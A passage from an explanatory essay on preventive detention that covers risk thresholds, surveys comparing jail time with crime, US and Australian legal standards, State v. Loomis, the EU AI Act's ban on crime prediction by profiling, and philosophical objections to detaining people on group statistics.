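| A violent crime compared with one detention | Threshold counting only needless detentions | Counting every detention | Counting every detention, if half the crimes are prevented |
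|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 100% | Never justified |
| 2 times as bad | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 times | 17% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| 20 times | 5% | 5% | 10% |

By the test in the third column, detention is worthwhile when *k* is larger than the number needed to detain. That number was 8.5 for a flag as strong as COMPAS's at a 3% base rate, so detaining everyone flagged would be worthwhile only to someone who thinks a violent offence is more than 8.5 times as bad as one detention.

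No single threshold is correct, because *k* depends on the crime and on what the state does to prevent it. Miller and Morris give the example of President Reagan's 1983 speech to the National Rifle Association, where everyone in the audience had to pass through a metal detector. They guess that the chance of an assassination attempt was one in a hundred million, but think the check was plainly reasonable because it inconvenienced each person very little and the harm would have been grave. A threshold for detention likewise means little unless the crime and the length of the detention are specified.

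### Which mistake is worse

Nigel Walker, a British criminologist, and Alexander Brooks, an American law professor, held that a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken confinement. Walker doubted that an unnecessarily long detention could count the same as a release that ends in tragedy. Brooks, defending American laws that confine some sex offenders after their prison terms, wrote that a mistaken confinement, however painful, is "simply not morally equivalent to a mistaken decision to release". David Boerner, who defended Washington State's version of these laws, compared them to medical triage. He argued that some people will suffer whatever the state does, so it should keep total suffering as low as possible.

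Meyerson, who quotes all three, thinks they have the comparison backwards. In her view, the state's duty not to wrong people comes before its duty to protect them from one another. Convicting an innocent man is unjust to him, but acquitting a guilty one is not an injustice to anybody, even the people he later hurts. She argues that the same priority applies to preventive detention, because a detained man loses the same liberty whether or not the state calls his detention punishment. She adds that these laws target unpopular people, such as sex offenders and the mentally ill, so officials may too readily believe exaggerated claims about how dangerous they are.

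She also rejects the comparison with triage. A doctor who gives a scarce drug to five patients instead of one is choosing between duties of the same kind, since all six need help. But a state that detains harmless people is harming them to prevent harm to others.

Stein and Meyerson disagree about more than the value of *k*. Both think mistaken confinement is worse, but Stein thinks so because it does more harm on average. Meyerson objects that he would have to change his mind if the harms turned out differently. She would allow detention only in exceptional cases, when someone is very likely to do grave harm in the near future and the state can show this by at least clear and convincing evidence. The legal scholar Grant Morris suggested a stricter rule for people with mental illness, which Meyerson describes as exacting. It would require a 90% chance of violence or serious self-harm within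 six months, proved beyond reasonable doubt.

Walker and Brooks have a point about severity, since a murder or rape is far worse than a few weeks in jail. But comparing one release with one confinement ignores how many people are confined. If 12% of flagged people will be violent, the state needlessly detains more than seven people for each violent one it holds. The laws Brooks defended also allow confinement with no fixed end, so a needless detention may take years of a person's life.

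Meyerson's position has a different difficulty. Any threshold short of certainty allows some needless detentions, and she needs to explain why one in ten, the rate at a 90% threshold, is tolerable when one in three or one in two is not. She points out that criminal trials also convict some innocent people because certainty is impossible. That supports a high threshold but doesn't show where a legislature should set it. In practice, a 90% threshold would rule out nearly all detention based on risk tools, because the share of people flagged for violence who went on to commit it has rarely come close to 90% in follow-up studies.

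### A survey on the harm of jail

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson used an online survey to study how people weigh the harm of detention against the harm of crime. Respondents compared spending time in jail with being the victim of a crime, imagining that each happened to them.

Stevenson described the survey in an episode of the University of Virginia School of Law podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a victim, so that they had both experiences in mind. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary. Those who preferred the month in jail might next choose between a year in jail and the burglary. After a few such choices, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. The survey also covered robbery and serious assault. Stevenson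 and Mayson avoided asking about a stranger's time in jail because they expected respondents to assume that the stranger had done something to deserve it.

The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson report that nearly a third of the sample had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and that another third had experienced crime themselves or through a loved one. Both groups' median answers were almost the same as the whole sample's.

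These answers imply a very high threshold. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, each month of detention must prevent at least one serious assault. Two weeks of detention would be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time, because two such detentions add up to one month and prevent one assault on average. Three months of detention would have to prevent three assaults, so it would not be justified even for someone who was certain to commit only one.

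Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose detention is justified in this way. In a study of COMPAS that they cite, only 2.5% of the highest risk group had a new arrest for violence within a month. At that rate, the state would have to jail 40 people for a month each to prevent one violent offence. At the median values, detention would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented, even if every offence were a serious assault.

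But answers varied widely around the median. Carter's *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (2021) reproduces the spread of answers from an early version of the study. The table shows how much jail time respondents considered as bad as each crime.

| Respondent | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
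| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

A respondent who thinks an assault is as bad as six months in jail should accept detention when the risk of assault is about 17% a month. For a respondent who says three and a half years, the threshold is 2.4% a month, just below the rate in the highest COMPAS group. About one respondent in ten gave an answer long enough that it could justify detaining that whole group.

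The finding that almost nobody is dangerous enough to detain also depends partly on using the median answer. A cost-benefit analysis normally adds up everyone's costs, which would mean using the average instead. On Carter's figures, the average for serious assault must be at least five months, because a tenth of respondents answered three and a half years or more. That would put the threshold below 20% a month, and a few extremely long answers could push it far lower. A good reason to use the median is that careless or exaggerated answers barely affect it.

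The survey also left out murder and sexual assault, which are often the crimes that most worry people who favour detention. Including them would lower the threshold, although they are much rarer and harder to predict. In the podcast, Stevenson says that a month in jail would have to prevent 30 burglaries, but this assumes that each day in jail does equal harm. If most of the harm comes in the first few days, for example because someone loses his job, a month is less than 30 times as bad as a day.

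Stevenson and Mayson wrote Inquest's *Choosing Freedom* with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, who had independently developed the same method. The four also acknowledge that people may not imagine jail or crime accurately, and that the method leaves out harm to families and communities. In their survey, Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant gender difference in theirs.

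The most contentious premise is that a defendant's suffering counts as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson base it on the presumption of innocence and the ban on punishment before trial. They admit that many people feel otherwise, and that it can seem unjust to give equal weight to someone credibly accused of threatening another person. But giving the defendant's suffering slightly less weight would not change their result. At the median values, a judge could justify detaining the highest COMPAS group only by treating a defendant's suffering as one-fortieth as important as a victim's.

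### What the law requires

Legislatures and courts have been much clearer about how strong the proof must be than about how high the risk must be. The table gives four American examples and one from Australia.

| Law | Risk required | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Civil commitment, under *Addington v. Texas* (1979) | Danger to himself or others | At least clear and convincing evidence |
| Texas death penalty, applied in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) | "A probability" of further violent crimes | Beyond reasonable doubt |
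| Federal bail, under the Bail Reform Act of 1984 | No release conditions would "reasonably assure" the safety of others | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Texas bail amendment (2025) | Bail would not reasonably protect the community | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Detention after a sentence in New South Wales | "Unacceptable risk" of another serious offence | High degree of probability |

In *Addington*, the US Supreme Court decided that the Constitution does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt for civil commitment, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove to that standard that someone was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. Miller and Morris think this reasoning confuses the level of risk with the standard of proof. Psychiatrists can't tell which patients will become violent, which limits how high a risk they can identify,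 but a state can still prove beyond reasonable doubt that a patient belongs to a high-risk group. Fourteen states already required that standard in commitment cases.

*Barefoot* shows that a strict standard of proof achieves little when the law does not define how high the risk must be. Before a Texas jury could sentence Thomas Barefoot to death for killing a police officer, it had to find beyond reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" he would commit more violent crimes. A juror who counted any chance above zero as "a probability" could be certain that there was one. Barefoot had no previous conviction for violence, but one psychiatrist put the probability at "one hundred percent and absolute", and another, who had never examined him, also testified that he would be violent. Both the majority and the dissenters in the Supreme Court accepted that such predictions were right at most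 one time in three, but the Court allowed the testimony, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984.

The Court was equally vague about detention before trial. *Schall v. Martin* (1984) upheld a New York law that let judges hold juveniles who posed a "serious risk" of committing another crime, but didn't specify how likely a crime had to be for the risk to count as serious. Critics had argued that nobody could predict this accurately. The Court replied that there was nothing "inherently unattainable" about predicting crime, and noted that the law limited detention to 17 days.

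Courts have also left open what kind of harm counts. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the defendant had tried to steal a jacket and was found not guilty by reason of insanity. The Supreme Court held that the attempted theft was enough to presume him dangerous, so the state could keep him in hospital longer than the maximum prison sentence for the crime.

The Bail Reform Act lets federal judges detain defendants before trial if no release conditions would reasonably assure public safety. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), reasoning that such detention is regulation rather than punishment and that the government's interest in safety can outweigh a defendant's interest in liberty. The Court called this detention a "carefully limited exception" but gave no method for weighing the two interests.

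The Act's standard of proof sets how certain a judge must be, but not how likely a crime must be. If clear and convincing evidence means about 75% certainty, as McCauliff's judges thought, a judge must be about 75% sure that release would not be reasonably safe, which is different from thinking there is a 75% chance of a crime. One judge might consider a 5% chance of violence unreasonable and another might accept 30%. Both could apply the Act in good faith and agree completely about the evidence, yet reach opposite decisions about the same man.

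When the law doesn't say how likely a crime must be to justify detention, the designers of a risk assessment tool may end up choosing the threshold. Mayson reports that New Jersey's bail reform, which took effect in 2017, allowed courts to detain a defendant solely because the risk assessment led to a recommendation of detention. If the Public Safety Assessment worked as well there as it had in Kentucky, about 8.6% of the defendants it flagged for violence would be arrested for a violent offence within six months. If every detention counts as a harm, that threshold makes sense only if a violent offence is at least about 12 times as bad as a detention, and no legislature had debated that ratio.

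Mayson suggests testing any proposed threshold on people who face no charge. She imagines a state that screens visitors to its Department of Motor Vehicles and jails everyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object. Someone who accepts the same threshold for defendants must explain why a criminal charge justifies jailing a person whose risk is no higher. Justice Stevens made a similar point in his dissent in *Salerno*. He would have allowed emergency detention on strong evidence of imminent danger, but he thought a pending charge should not count in judging how dangerous someone is.

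Miller and Morris accept that a person's legal status can matter even when his risk stays the same. They imagine a 16-year-old with a one-in-twenty chance of committing a violent crime in the next six months. In their view, the state may not lock him up for that risk alone, but if a court convicts him of shoplifting, the judge may consider the risk when choosing a sentence within the range he deserves for the shoplifting. For Miller and Morris, then, a one-in-three risk can affect how long the state holds a convicted person, but it can't by itself justify detaining someone.

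Recent American legislation has not set a minimum probability of crime for detention either. In November 2025, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail in some cases of murder, aggravated sexual assault and other serious crimes. Prosecutors must show by clear and convincing evidence that bail would not reasonably protect the community. If they argue instead that the defendant would deliberately miss court, they need only show that this is more likely than not. The amendment sets these two standards of proof but does not define how much danger justifies detention.

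New South Wales comes closer to stating a level of risk. Under its Crimes (High Risk Offenders) Act 2006, the state's Supreme Court can keep some people convicted of serious sexual or violent offences in custody after their sentences end. The court must be satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that the person poses an "unacceptable risk" of committing another serious offence, but the offence itself need not be more likely than not. The court must therefore be very sure of a risk that may be below 50%. This separates how sure the court must be from how high the risk must be, much as Miller and Morris recommend.

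On the simplest formula, a threshold below 50% makes sense only if a missed offence is worse than a needless detention, as Walker and Brooks believed. If every detention counts as a harm, even one that prevents an offence, the offence must be more than twice as bad as the detention, which can last up to five years under a single order. The Act sets no minimum risk, so judges must decide how far below 50% to go.

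## Whether group statistics can justify detaining an individual

Defenders of preventive detention have an answer to the complaint about needless detentions, which is that criminal courts make the same kind of mistake. The American law professors Alan Dershowitz and Christopher Slobogin have both drawn this comparison, which Meyerson sets out before rejecting it. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A criminal trial never establishes guilt with certainty. Jurors convict when guilt is probable enough to leave no reasonable doubt.
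2. Courts therefore convict some innocent people.
3. Most of us accept this as the price of having criminal courts.
4. Preventive detention also acts on a probability and also confines some people by mistake.
5. So the existence of false positives can't by itself condemn preventive detention.

Slobogin argued in 2003 that findings of guilt are themselves seriously inaccurate, and that anyone who accepts them "may be hard-pressed to criticize a preventive detention regime on unreliability grounds".

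This conclusion still leaves room to object to the number of false positives. If jurors convict only when they are at least 90% sure, and their confidence is well founded, at most about one in ten people they convict is innocent. At a 3% base rate, a violence flag as strong as COMPAS's is wrong about roughly 88 of every 100 people it flags. Someone could consistently accept the jurors' error rate and reject the flag's.

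Meyerson argues that predictions rest on a kind of evidence that no court would accept as proof of guilt. Her objection would apply even to a prediction that the state had proved beyond reasonable doubt.

### The prison yard

Her main example comes from Nesson's *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979). Twenty-five identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with one guard, who trips and apparently knocks himself out. The prisoners argue, and one hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The hidden man then comes out and mixes with the rest. The only witness is too far away to tell the prisoners apart.

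Prosecutors charge one of the 25, whom Meyerson calls John. The chance that he is guilty is 24 in 25, or 96%, which is above the 90% or so that American judges have equated with proof beyond reasonable doubt. Yet most people think a court should not convict him. If it could convict John, it could convict all 25 on the same evidence, knowing that one was innocent. If only one of 1,000 prisoners were innocent, the chance of guilt would rise to 99.9%, but convicting John would seem no more acceptable. Nesson concluded that the reasonable doubt standard rules out an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood" to one person's guilt.

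This reluctance remains even if prosecutors can explain why they have no evidence about John in particular, so suspicion that they are hiding something doesn't explain it. Confusion about statistics doesn't explain it either, because "24 out of 25" is easy to understand. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that people may be reacting partly to how "starkly numerical" the evidence is, but that can't be the whole reason. In a 1945 Massachusetts case that Thomson (1986) cites in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, a bus had caused an accident on a street where only one company had a franchise to run buses. The court found that evidence too weak to hold the company liable, although it contained no statistics.

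### What the 96% lacks

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, developing an idea of John Maynard Keynes, held that a probability has weight as well as size. Its weight is how much of the relevant evidence it takes into account. John's 96% chance of being guilty is based on a single fact, his presence in the yard. Suppose the police then find sawdust from the shed on his sleeve. The man who hid in the shed would certainly have picked up sawdust there, but only one in 50 of the others would have. John's chance of being guilty drops to 32%.

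Meyerson contrasts this with a second version of the case, in which an eyewitness thinks one of the attackers looked like John, and John had a motive. If this evidence also makes his guilt 96% probable, that figure is based on far more information, so it is much less likely that some undiscovered fact would clear him.

Thomson thinks such statistical evidence lacks a causal link to the fact it is supposed to prove. In her example, a weaving taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to a company called Red Cab. That makes Red Cab 60% likely to be responsible, which is nominally enough for a civil claim, but nothing connects the 60% to this accident. A witness who saw a red taxi would supply a connection, because the taxi's colour would explain what he saw. So would a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening, which could have caused the accident.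 There would also be a connection if a red taxi with a plainly drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on shortly afterwards, because his drunkenness could explain both accidents. Being in the prison yard, by contrast, neither caused the killing nor resulted from it.

Statistics can sometimes supply the causal link. If an employer's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, this suggests an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer turned down a particular applicant. But Thomson argues that a jury that convicts John on the 96% is only lucky if it turns out to be right. She compares this to a lottery. Someone whose friend holds 5 of the 100 tickets has good reason to expect the friend to lose, but doesn't know it. Someone who learns that the seller tore up a ticket's stub before the draw can know that the ticket will lose,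 because the missing stub guarantees it. Thomson doesn't claim that causally linked evidence is always more reliable, since eyewitnesses make many mistakes.

The legal scholar Alex Stein judges evidence by whether the accused can test it as it applies to him. Fingerprint evidence relies on the generalisation that practically no two people have the same prints, but a defendant can cross-examine the expert or give an alibi. John can only accept the 96% figure. Stein accepts the arithmetic, but he thinks the prosecution should bear the risk that missing evidence might have changed the result.

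Meyerson applies this reasoning to prediction. When the state detains a man because 75% of people with his score reoffend, unknown facts might distinguish him from most of that group, just as they might distinguish John from the other prisoners. A criminal court can refuse to convict on such evidence, but officials trying to prevent a crime have no other kind. She concludes that criminal trials are not unreliable in this way, so the comparison with wrongful convictions fails.

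Some scholars, including Krauss (2022) in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argue that statistics can be enough for a conviction. One objection to the usual view, that they are not enough, is that a court may convict on the word of an eyewitness who is less reliable than the statistic it refuses to consider.

### Whether a risk score is like the yard

The comparison with the yard is weakest on causation. Meyerson notes that if the yard had held 50 prisoners, there would be no reason to think that 48 of them would have joined the attack. The 96% reflects only who happened to be there. A well-tested reoffending rate is more stable. If researchers followed twice as many men with the same score, they would expect about twice as many to reoffend, although rates vary from place to place. Past violence may also share a cause with future violence, such as heavy drinking.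 If so, it is more like the taxi driver's drunkenness than like presence in the yard.

Other items on risk tools have no obvious causal link to crime. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide lowers a man's risk score if he injured the victim of his latest offence, if that victim was female, or if he has schizophrenia. In *Principles of Risk Assessment*, Slobogin describes OxRec, a tool for people leaving prison that uses the divorce, welfare and crime rates in a person's neighbourhood. He calls the reasons for including its items strictly statistical.

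A causal link between a risk factor and offending is a good reason to trust the group's rate, but it doesn't show whether a particular person will offend, because a cause doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Drinking, for example, makes some men violent and not others, and a risk score doesn't show which kind of drinker a given man is.

Relying on a psychiatrist instead of a tool doesn't avoid the problem of judging an individual from a group. Meyerson agrees with Eric Janus and Robert Prentky that a clinician who isn't comparing a patient with earlier ones is only guessing. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer makes the same point about customs officers. One officer might search every traveller who paid cash, is travelling alone and is wearing loose clothes. Another might follow his instincts, but those also come from experience with past smugglers. If judging people from groups is wrong,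 it is wrong in every prediction, whether a person or a tool makes it.

The biggest difference from the yard case is that the police can't look for evidence of a crime that hasn't happened. In the yard, somebody knows who hid in the shed and there may be traces to find, so refusing to convict on the 96% gives the police a reason to investigate. For Meyerson, this difference means that detention must meet a much stricter test than an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. A defender of detention could reply that it is unreasonable to demand evidence that can't exist, and that the same demand would stop a state from quarantining people exposed to a deadly disease, which Meyerson would allow.

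Sometimes, however, there is evidence of what someone is planning now, such as a threat or a recently bought weapon. This evidence meets Thomson's test because a plan could help cause the crime, and it meets Stein's because the person can dispute having made one. A state could require such evidence before detaining anyone and use scores only to decide whose case to examine closely. But this rule would do little about unplanned violence.

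The comparison with trials therefore doesn't justify detention on a score alone. Courts tolerate the mistakes that remain after both sides have looked for evidence about the defendant. When a probation officer flags someone by working through seven facts in fifteen minutes, neither side has yet looked for that evidence.

Slobogin calls it a fallacy to say that group data can't support conclusions about individuals. But he now sets demanding conditions that a tool must meet before a court uses it to lengthen someone's confinement. He wants it to predict serious violence over a short period, perhaps a year, and to show whether something milder than prison would work. He also wants researchers to have tested it on similar people. He thinks tools will rarely meet these standards.

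Slobogin's requirement of an AUC of about 0.75 is less protective than it looks. He asks for that figure because lawyers often equate clear and convincing evidence with 75% certainty, but an AUC doesn't measure certainty about a flagged person, because it doesn't depend on how common the crime is. When only 3% of people commit the crime, a flag from such a tool might be right just one time in ten. His separate requirement of a high enough probability of offending matters much more.

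### The right to individual treatment

Critics often say that statistical prediction violates a right to individual treatment. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that this right protects people from bearing extra burdens because others who resemble them did wrong. On this view, jailing a man because of his score unjustifiably burdens him for what earlier men with the same score did. The right must be more than a right to a decision tailored to the person, because an algorithm that uses hundreds of facts may tailor its results more closely than a judge can.

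She also uses an idea close to Cohen's concept of weight. Before officials harm someone, their confidence that the harm is justified must be both high and resilient, meaning that few new facts could lower it below the threshold for acting. She holds that statistical evidence alone can't make their confidence resilient enough.

That seems too strong, because resilience depends partly on how far someone is above the threshold. Suppose a court detains people with at least a 25% chance of violence. A man at 30% would fall below the threshold if the court learned a fact about him that is 1.3 times as common among men who don't commit violence as among men who do. For a man at 60%, the fact would have to be more than 4.5 times as common. (In OxRec's first test, 60% of the people it rated high risk committed a violent offence within two years.) A score just above the threshold is therefore a weak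 reason to detain someone, though a much higher score is a stronger one.

Jorgensen would allow courts and police to use a predictor only if people can control it and know that it counts against them. If using it still imposes unavoidable burdens on some people, it must benefit those same people more than it burdens them. Age, sex and race fail this test because people cannot control them. Neighbourhood, income and education also fail, because poor people often have little chance of changing them. The test would probably rule out the ORAS-PAT items on age at first arrest, work and housing. She doubts that the predictors left on a typical tool would be accurate enough to justify using it.

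If people know which facts count, they may try to manipulate their scores. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only when a predictor has little to do with crime. If buying large amounts of a fertiliser that bomb-makers use raises a person's score, someone who stops buying it to lower his score also becomes less dangerous.

She is also wary of using scores only to release low-risk people. Those released would tend to be better off, and once only marginalised people remained in jail, it would be harder to win support for further reform. She thinks this partial fix might be worse than doing nothing. But keeping low-risk defendants in jail to maintain pressure for reform would harm them for the sake of others, which is what she objects to in statistical detention.

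### Individual grounds in American courts

American courts have insisted on individual evidence more firmly when establishing what someone has done than when predicting what he will do. In *United States v. Shonubi*, which Jorgensen recounts, the trial court needed to estimate how much heroin a man had smuggled into the country over eight trips. Prosecutors relied on average seizures from other smugglers arrested at the same airport. In 1997 an appeals court rejected the estimate because the figures described drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi in particular. Yet a judge estimating how likely he was to smuggle again could have used similar figures.

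In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the US Supreme Court condemned the use of a defendant's race as evidence of future danger and said that "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." Slobogin observes that this statement, taken literally, would seem to forbid every sentence based on risk, but he reads the decision as being about race because the Court has upheld death sentences based on dangerousness.

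The best-known ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that a score based on group data violated his right to an individual sentence. He also argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret, an objection close to Stein's demand for evidence that the accused can test.

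The court upheld the sentence, finding that the judge had other reasons for it. It thought the secrecy of the scoring method was acceptable because Loomis could check the answers and records that went into his score. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score must never be the deciding factor. Reports with a COMPAS score must also include a warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

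This compromise is hard to apply. The Wisconsin court also let judges use the score to decide whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision. For someone who may go to prison, that is almost the same as deciding whether to imprison him. If a judge would have chosen probation but changes her mind when she sees the score, the score determined the sentence, even if she gives other reasons.

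### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, roughly means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban exists because the law should judge people on what they have actually done. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

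The word "solely" limits the ban. It doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add that other elements may take a system outside the ban, but only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban also doesn't cover forecasts about places, predictions of administrative offences or systems used only for national security. It may cover private companies acting for the police, and banks that the law requires to screen customers for money laundering.

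A probation service can therefore probably still use a reoffending score if an officer seriously weighs it alongside the person's convictions and other facts. A points scale that an officer scores by hand, like the ORAS-PAT, is probably not an AI system.

Banning officials from acting on a profile alone, which would be like convicting John because he was in the yard, only partly answers Meyerson's objection. A past conviction for assault is evidence about that assault. Adding it to a score may improve the prediction of what the person will do next, but that prediction still depends on what similar people did.

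Tools that predict reoffending but fall outside the ban count as "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements such as human oversight from 2 December 2027. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements by 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

Governments can act against a tool without waiting for these rules. The Dutch probation service was using OxRec about 44,000 times a year when the justice ministry told it to adjust or stop using the tool. An investigation had found that OxRec relied on outdated data, broke privacy law, risked discrimination and misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The Future of Privacy Forum doesn't explain what "misjudged" means. If a quarter of the scores were miscalculated, the people concerned had good reason to complain, however they later behaved. But the figure may only mean that a quarter of the predictions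 didn't come true, which would not by itself show that anything was wrong with the tool.

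## Whether it is fair to detain people for crimes they have not committed

Many objections to detaining people based on risk scores would be weaker if the scores were much more accurate. In 1972, von Hirsch used a thought experiment to identify which objections would remain.

In his imagined system, a convicted man serves his full sentence. If he then seems very likely to commit a serious crime, the state moves him to a special institution instead of letting him go. The state makes life there as pleasant as it can for someone who isn't allowed to leave, and it doesn't force him into treatment. He stays until the prediction changes, which may never happen.

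Some laws came close to detaining people for crimes they had not committed. Maryland could hold someone indefinitely after a first conviction, sometimes for a fairly minor offence, if a court found him an "actual danger to society" and either emotionally unbalanced or intellectually deficient. According to Miller and Morris, England once kept habitual criminals locked up after their sentences ended, but gave them more comforts and recreation because it was no longer punishing them.

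### What remains when predictions are accurate

Von Hirsch considers preventive confinement unjust if its predictions produce many false positives, however much crime it prevents. Even if the predictions went wrong no more often than criminal trials do, he thinks it would still be unacceptable to confine people who had never broken the law, mainly because people would lose control over whether they stay free. A person who obeys ordinary criminal law can expect the state to leave him alone, and he can plan his life around that. Under preventive confinement, his freedom would depend on how officials assess his tendencies, which he can't easily foresee or change.

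Von Hirsch argues that leaving people alone until they act limits state power, whatever causes their behaviour, so his argument doesn't require a belief in free will. He also fears that officials could slightly change the data or the equations to turn an accurate tool into one that picked out a racial or political group, and that few judges or voters would be able to tell.

He finds that a past conviction doesn't remove either objection. The man in the special institution has already served his sentence, and accurate predictions would show that some people with no convictions are more dangerous than he is. Calling the extra time punishment makes matters worse, because one robber could then serve life while another who did the same thing went home after a few years. Calling it treatment doesn't help either, because the state can't normally force treatment on a sane adult and would have to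 justify it by saying that he is dangerous.

Von Hirsch's argument about choice is weaker for convicted people than he allows. A legislature could announce that anyone who commits a second serious assault may face indefinite confinement, and people could avoid that risk by not committing one. He replies that the offender's fate would still depend on the prediction, not on the quality of his act. That is true, but the offender, unlike someone confined without any conviction, would at least have had a way to avoid the risk.

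Meyerson also objects that preventive detention denies people the chance to choose well, but she thinks this matters most for those who would have chosen not to offend. On her view, accurate predictions would remove much of the objection, since nearly everyone detained would otherwise have hurt someone. It is hard to see much value in having the chance to commit a murder. Greater accuracy would not reduce the danger of abuse, and might make people trust the system too much, so that danger is the more lasting of von Hirsch's two objections.

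### Shifting the risk

Defenders of preventive detention point out that the state must either leave possible victims at risk of attack or put someone it considers dangerous at risk of unnecessary detention. Floud and Young, whose work led to a 1981 report for the Howard League, a British penal reform charity, described the state's task as "a just redistribution of risk". David Wood, whom Meyerson discusses, similarly argued that the state may shift the loss from possible victims to the person likely to harm them, because it isn't punishing him.

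Miller and Morris compare detaining someone for a predicted crime to banning a harmful pesticide. Consumers bear the risk if the government allows the pesticide, and farmers bear the cost if the government bans it, so the government has to decide who should bear the burden.

The argument is most persuasive when the person detained has created the risk, as a man does when he threatens to kill his former wife. It is less persuasive for a man with a high score who would never hurt anyone, because he has created no risk and is detained for resembling people who would. Floud and Young tried to meet this difficulty with four conditions, which Bottoms and Brownsword (1982) examine in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*. The offender must threaten grave harm, be at fault, and have caused or risked grave harm before, and there must be no less restrictive way of dealing with him.

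These conditions would forbid the state from quarantining a carrier of a deadly disease who is blameless and has never infected anybody, yet most people think it may do so. Floud and Young also proposed a right to be presumed free of harmful intentions, which a person keeps until a court convicts him. This right protects ordinary citizens from preventive detention, but it doesn't protect a carrier, because the danger he poses doesn't depend on his intentions. According to Bottoms and Brownsword, Floud and Young could avoid a contradiction only by limiting their principle of redistributing risk to preventive sentencing. That limit weakens the principle, because it then can't explain quarantine, the case in which shifting risk is least controversial.

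Meyerson thinks quarantine is easier to justify than preventive detention because a carrier can't choose to stop being infectious, whereas a potential attacker can choose not to attack. Detaining a potential attacker means assuming he will make the wrong choice. Quarantine is also usually short and often based on stronger scientific evidence. Miller and Morris, though, find it odd that people accept detention more readily for those they consider less to blame.

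Disease carriers have less control than dangerous people over whether they harm others, but many can avoid infecting anyone by staying at home. Meyerson notes that the use of public health powers against people with AIDS has caused controversy. A fair health authority would first ask carriers to isolate themselves and would lock them up only if they couldn't or wouldn't. The same reasoning suggests offering dangerous people supervision or treatment in the community before detaining them.

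### A certain loss and a possible harm

Bottoms and Brownsword base their own approach on Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights, which holds that the state must treat every citizen with equal concern and respect, and that only a competing right can defeat an individual's right. They conclude that the certain loss of the offender's freedom through detention outweighs the possible violation of someone else's right to safety after release.

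The contrast looks less sharp when the state decides about many people at once. If 100 men each have a 30% chance of attacking someone, some of them almost certainly will, and the expected number of attacks is about 30 if each attacker strikes once. But if the victims could be anyone in a town of 100,000, each resident's chance of being attacked is only about 1 in 3,300, while detention would take away the freedom of all 100 men. People who think rights belong to individuals would see that as a strong reason to release the men.

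This reason against detention is much weaker when the likely victim is known. If a man has threatened to kill his former wife, she bears nearly all of the risk, and her claim to protection could outweigh his claim to freedom. Certainty also can't be the only consideration, because quarantine too imposes a certain loss to prevent a possible harm. How likely and how serious the harm is must also count.

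Meyerson argues that people who seem dangerous have a right to have the community bear most of the risk of error. She doesn't apply this to every rule based on averages. In her view, the state may make all airline pilots retire at a certain age, although some still have excellent eyesight and reflexes, because the burden is tolerable and the rule is practical. She wants a much closer fit between the rule and the danger when the state takes away someone's liberty, or when it sorts people by race or sex.

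Meyerson takes as her model the way American courts examine laws that classify people. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let women buy alcohol at 18 but made men wait until 21. Young men were statistically more likely to drink and drive, but many never would. She thinks detention calls for similarly strict scrutiny, even when it doesn't classify people by sex or race.

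She does not say that the community must bear all of the risk. A rule that the state may detain only people who really would cause harm, which she attributes to von Hirsch, would make prevention almost impossible. Her position leaves open who within the community should bear the risk. In practice it may fall mainly on the families and neighbours of the people released, so a state that accepted her argument would have good reason to spend money on protecting those families and neighbours.

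### The same risk without a criminal charge

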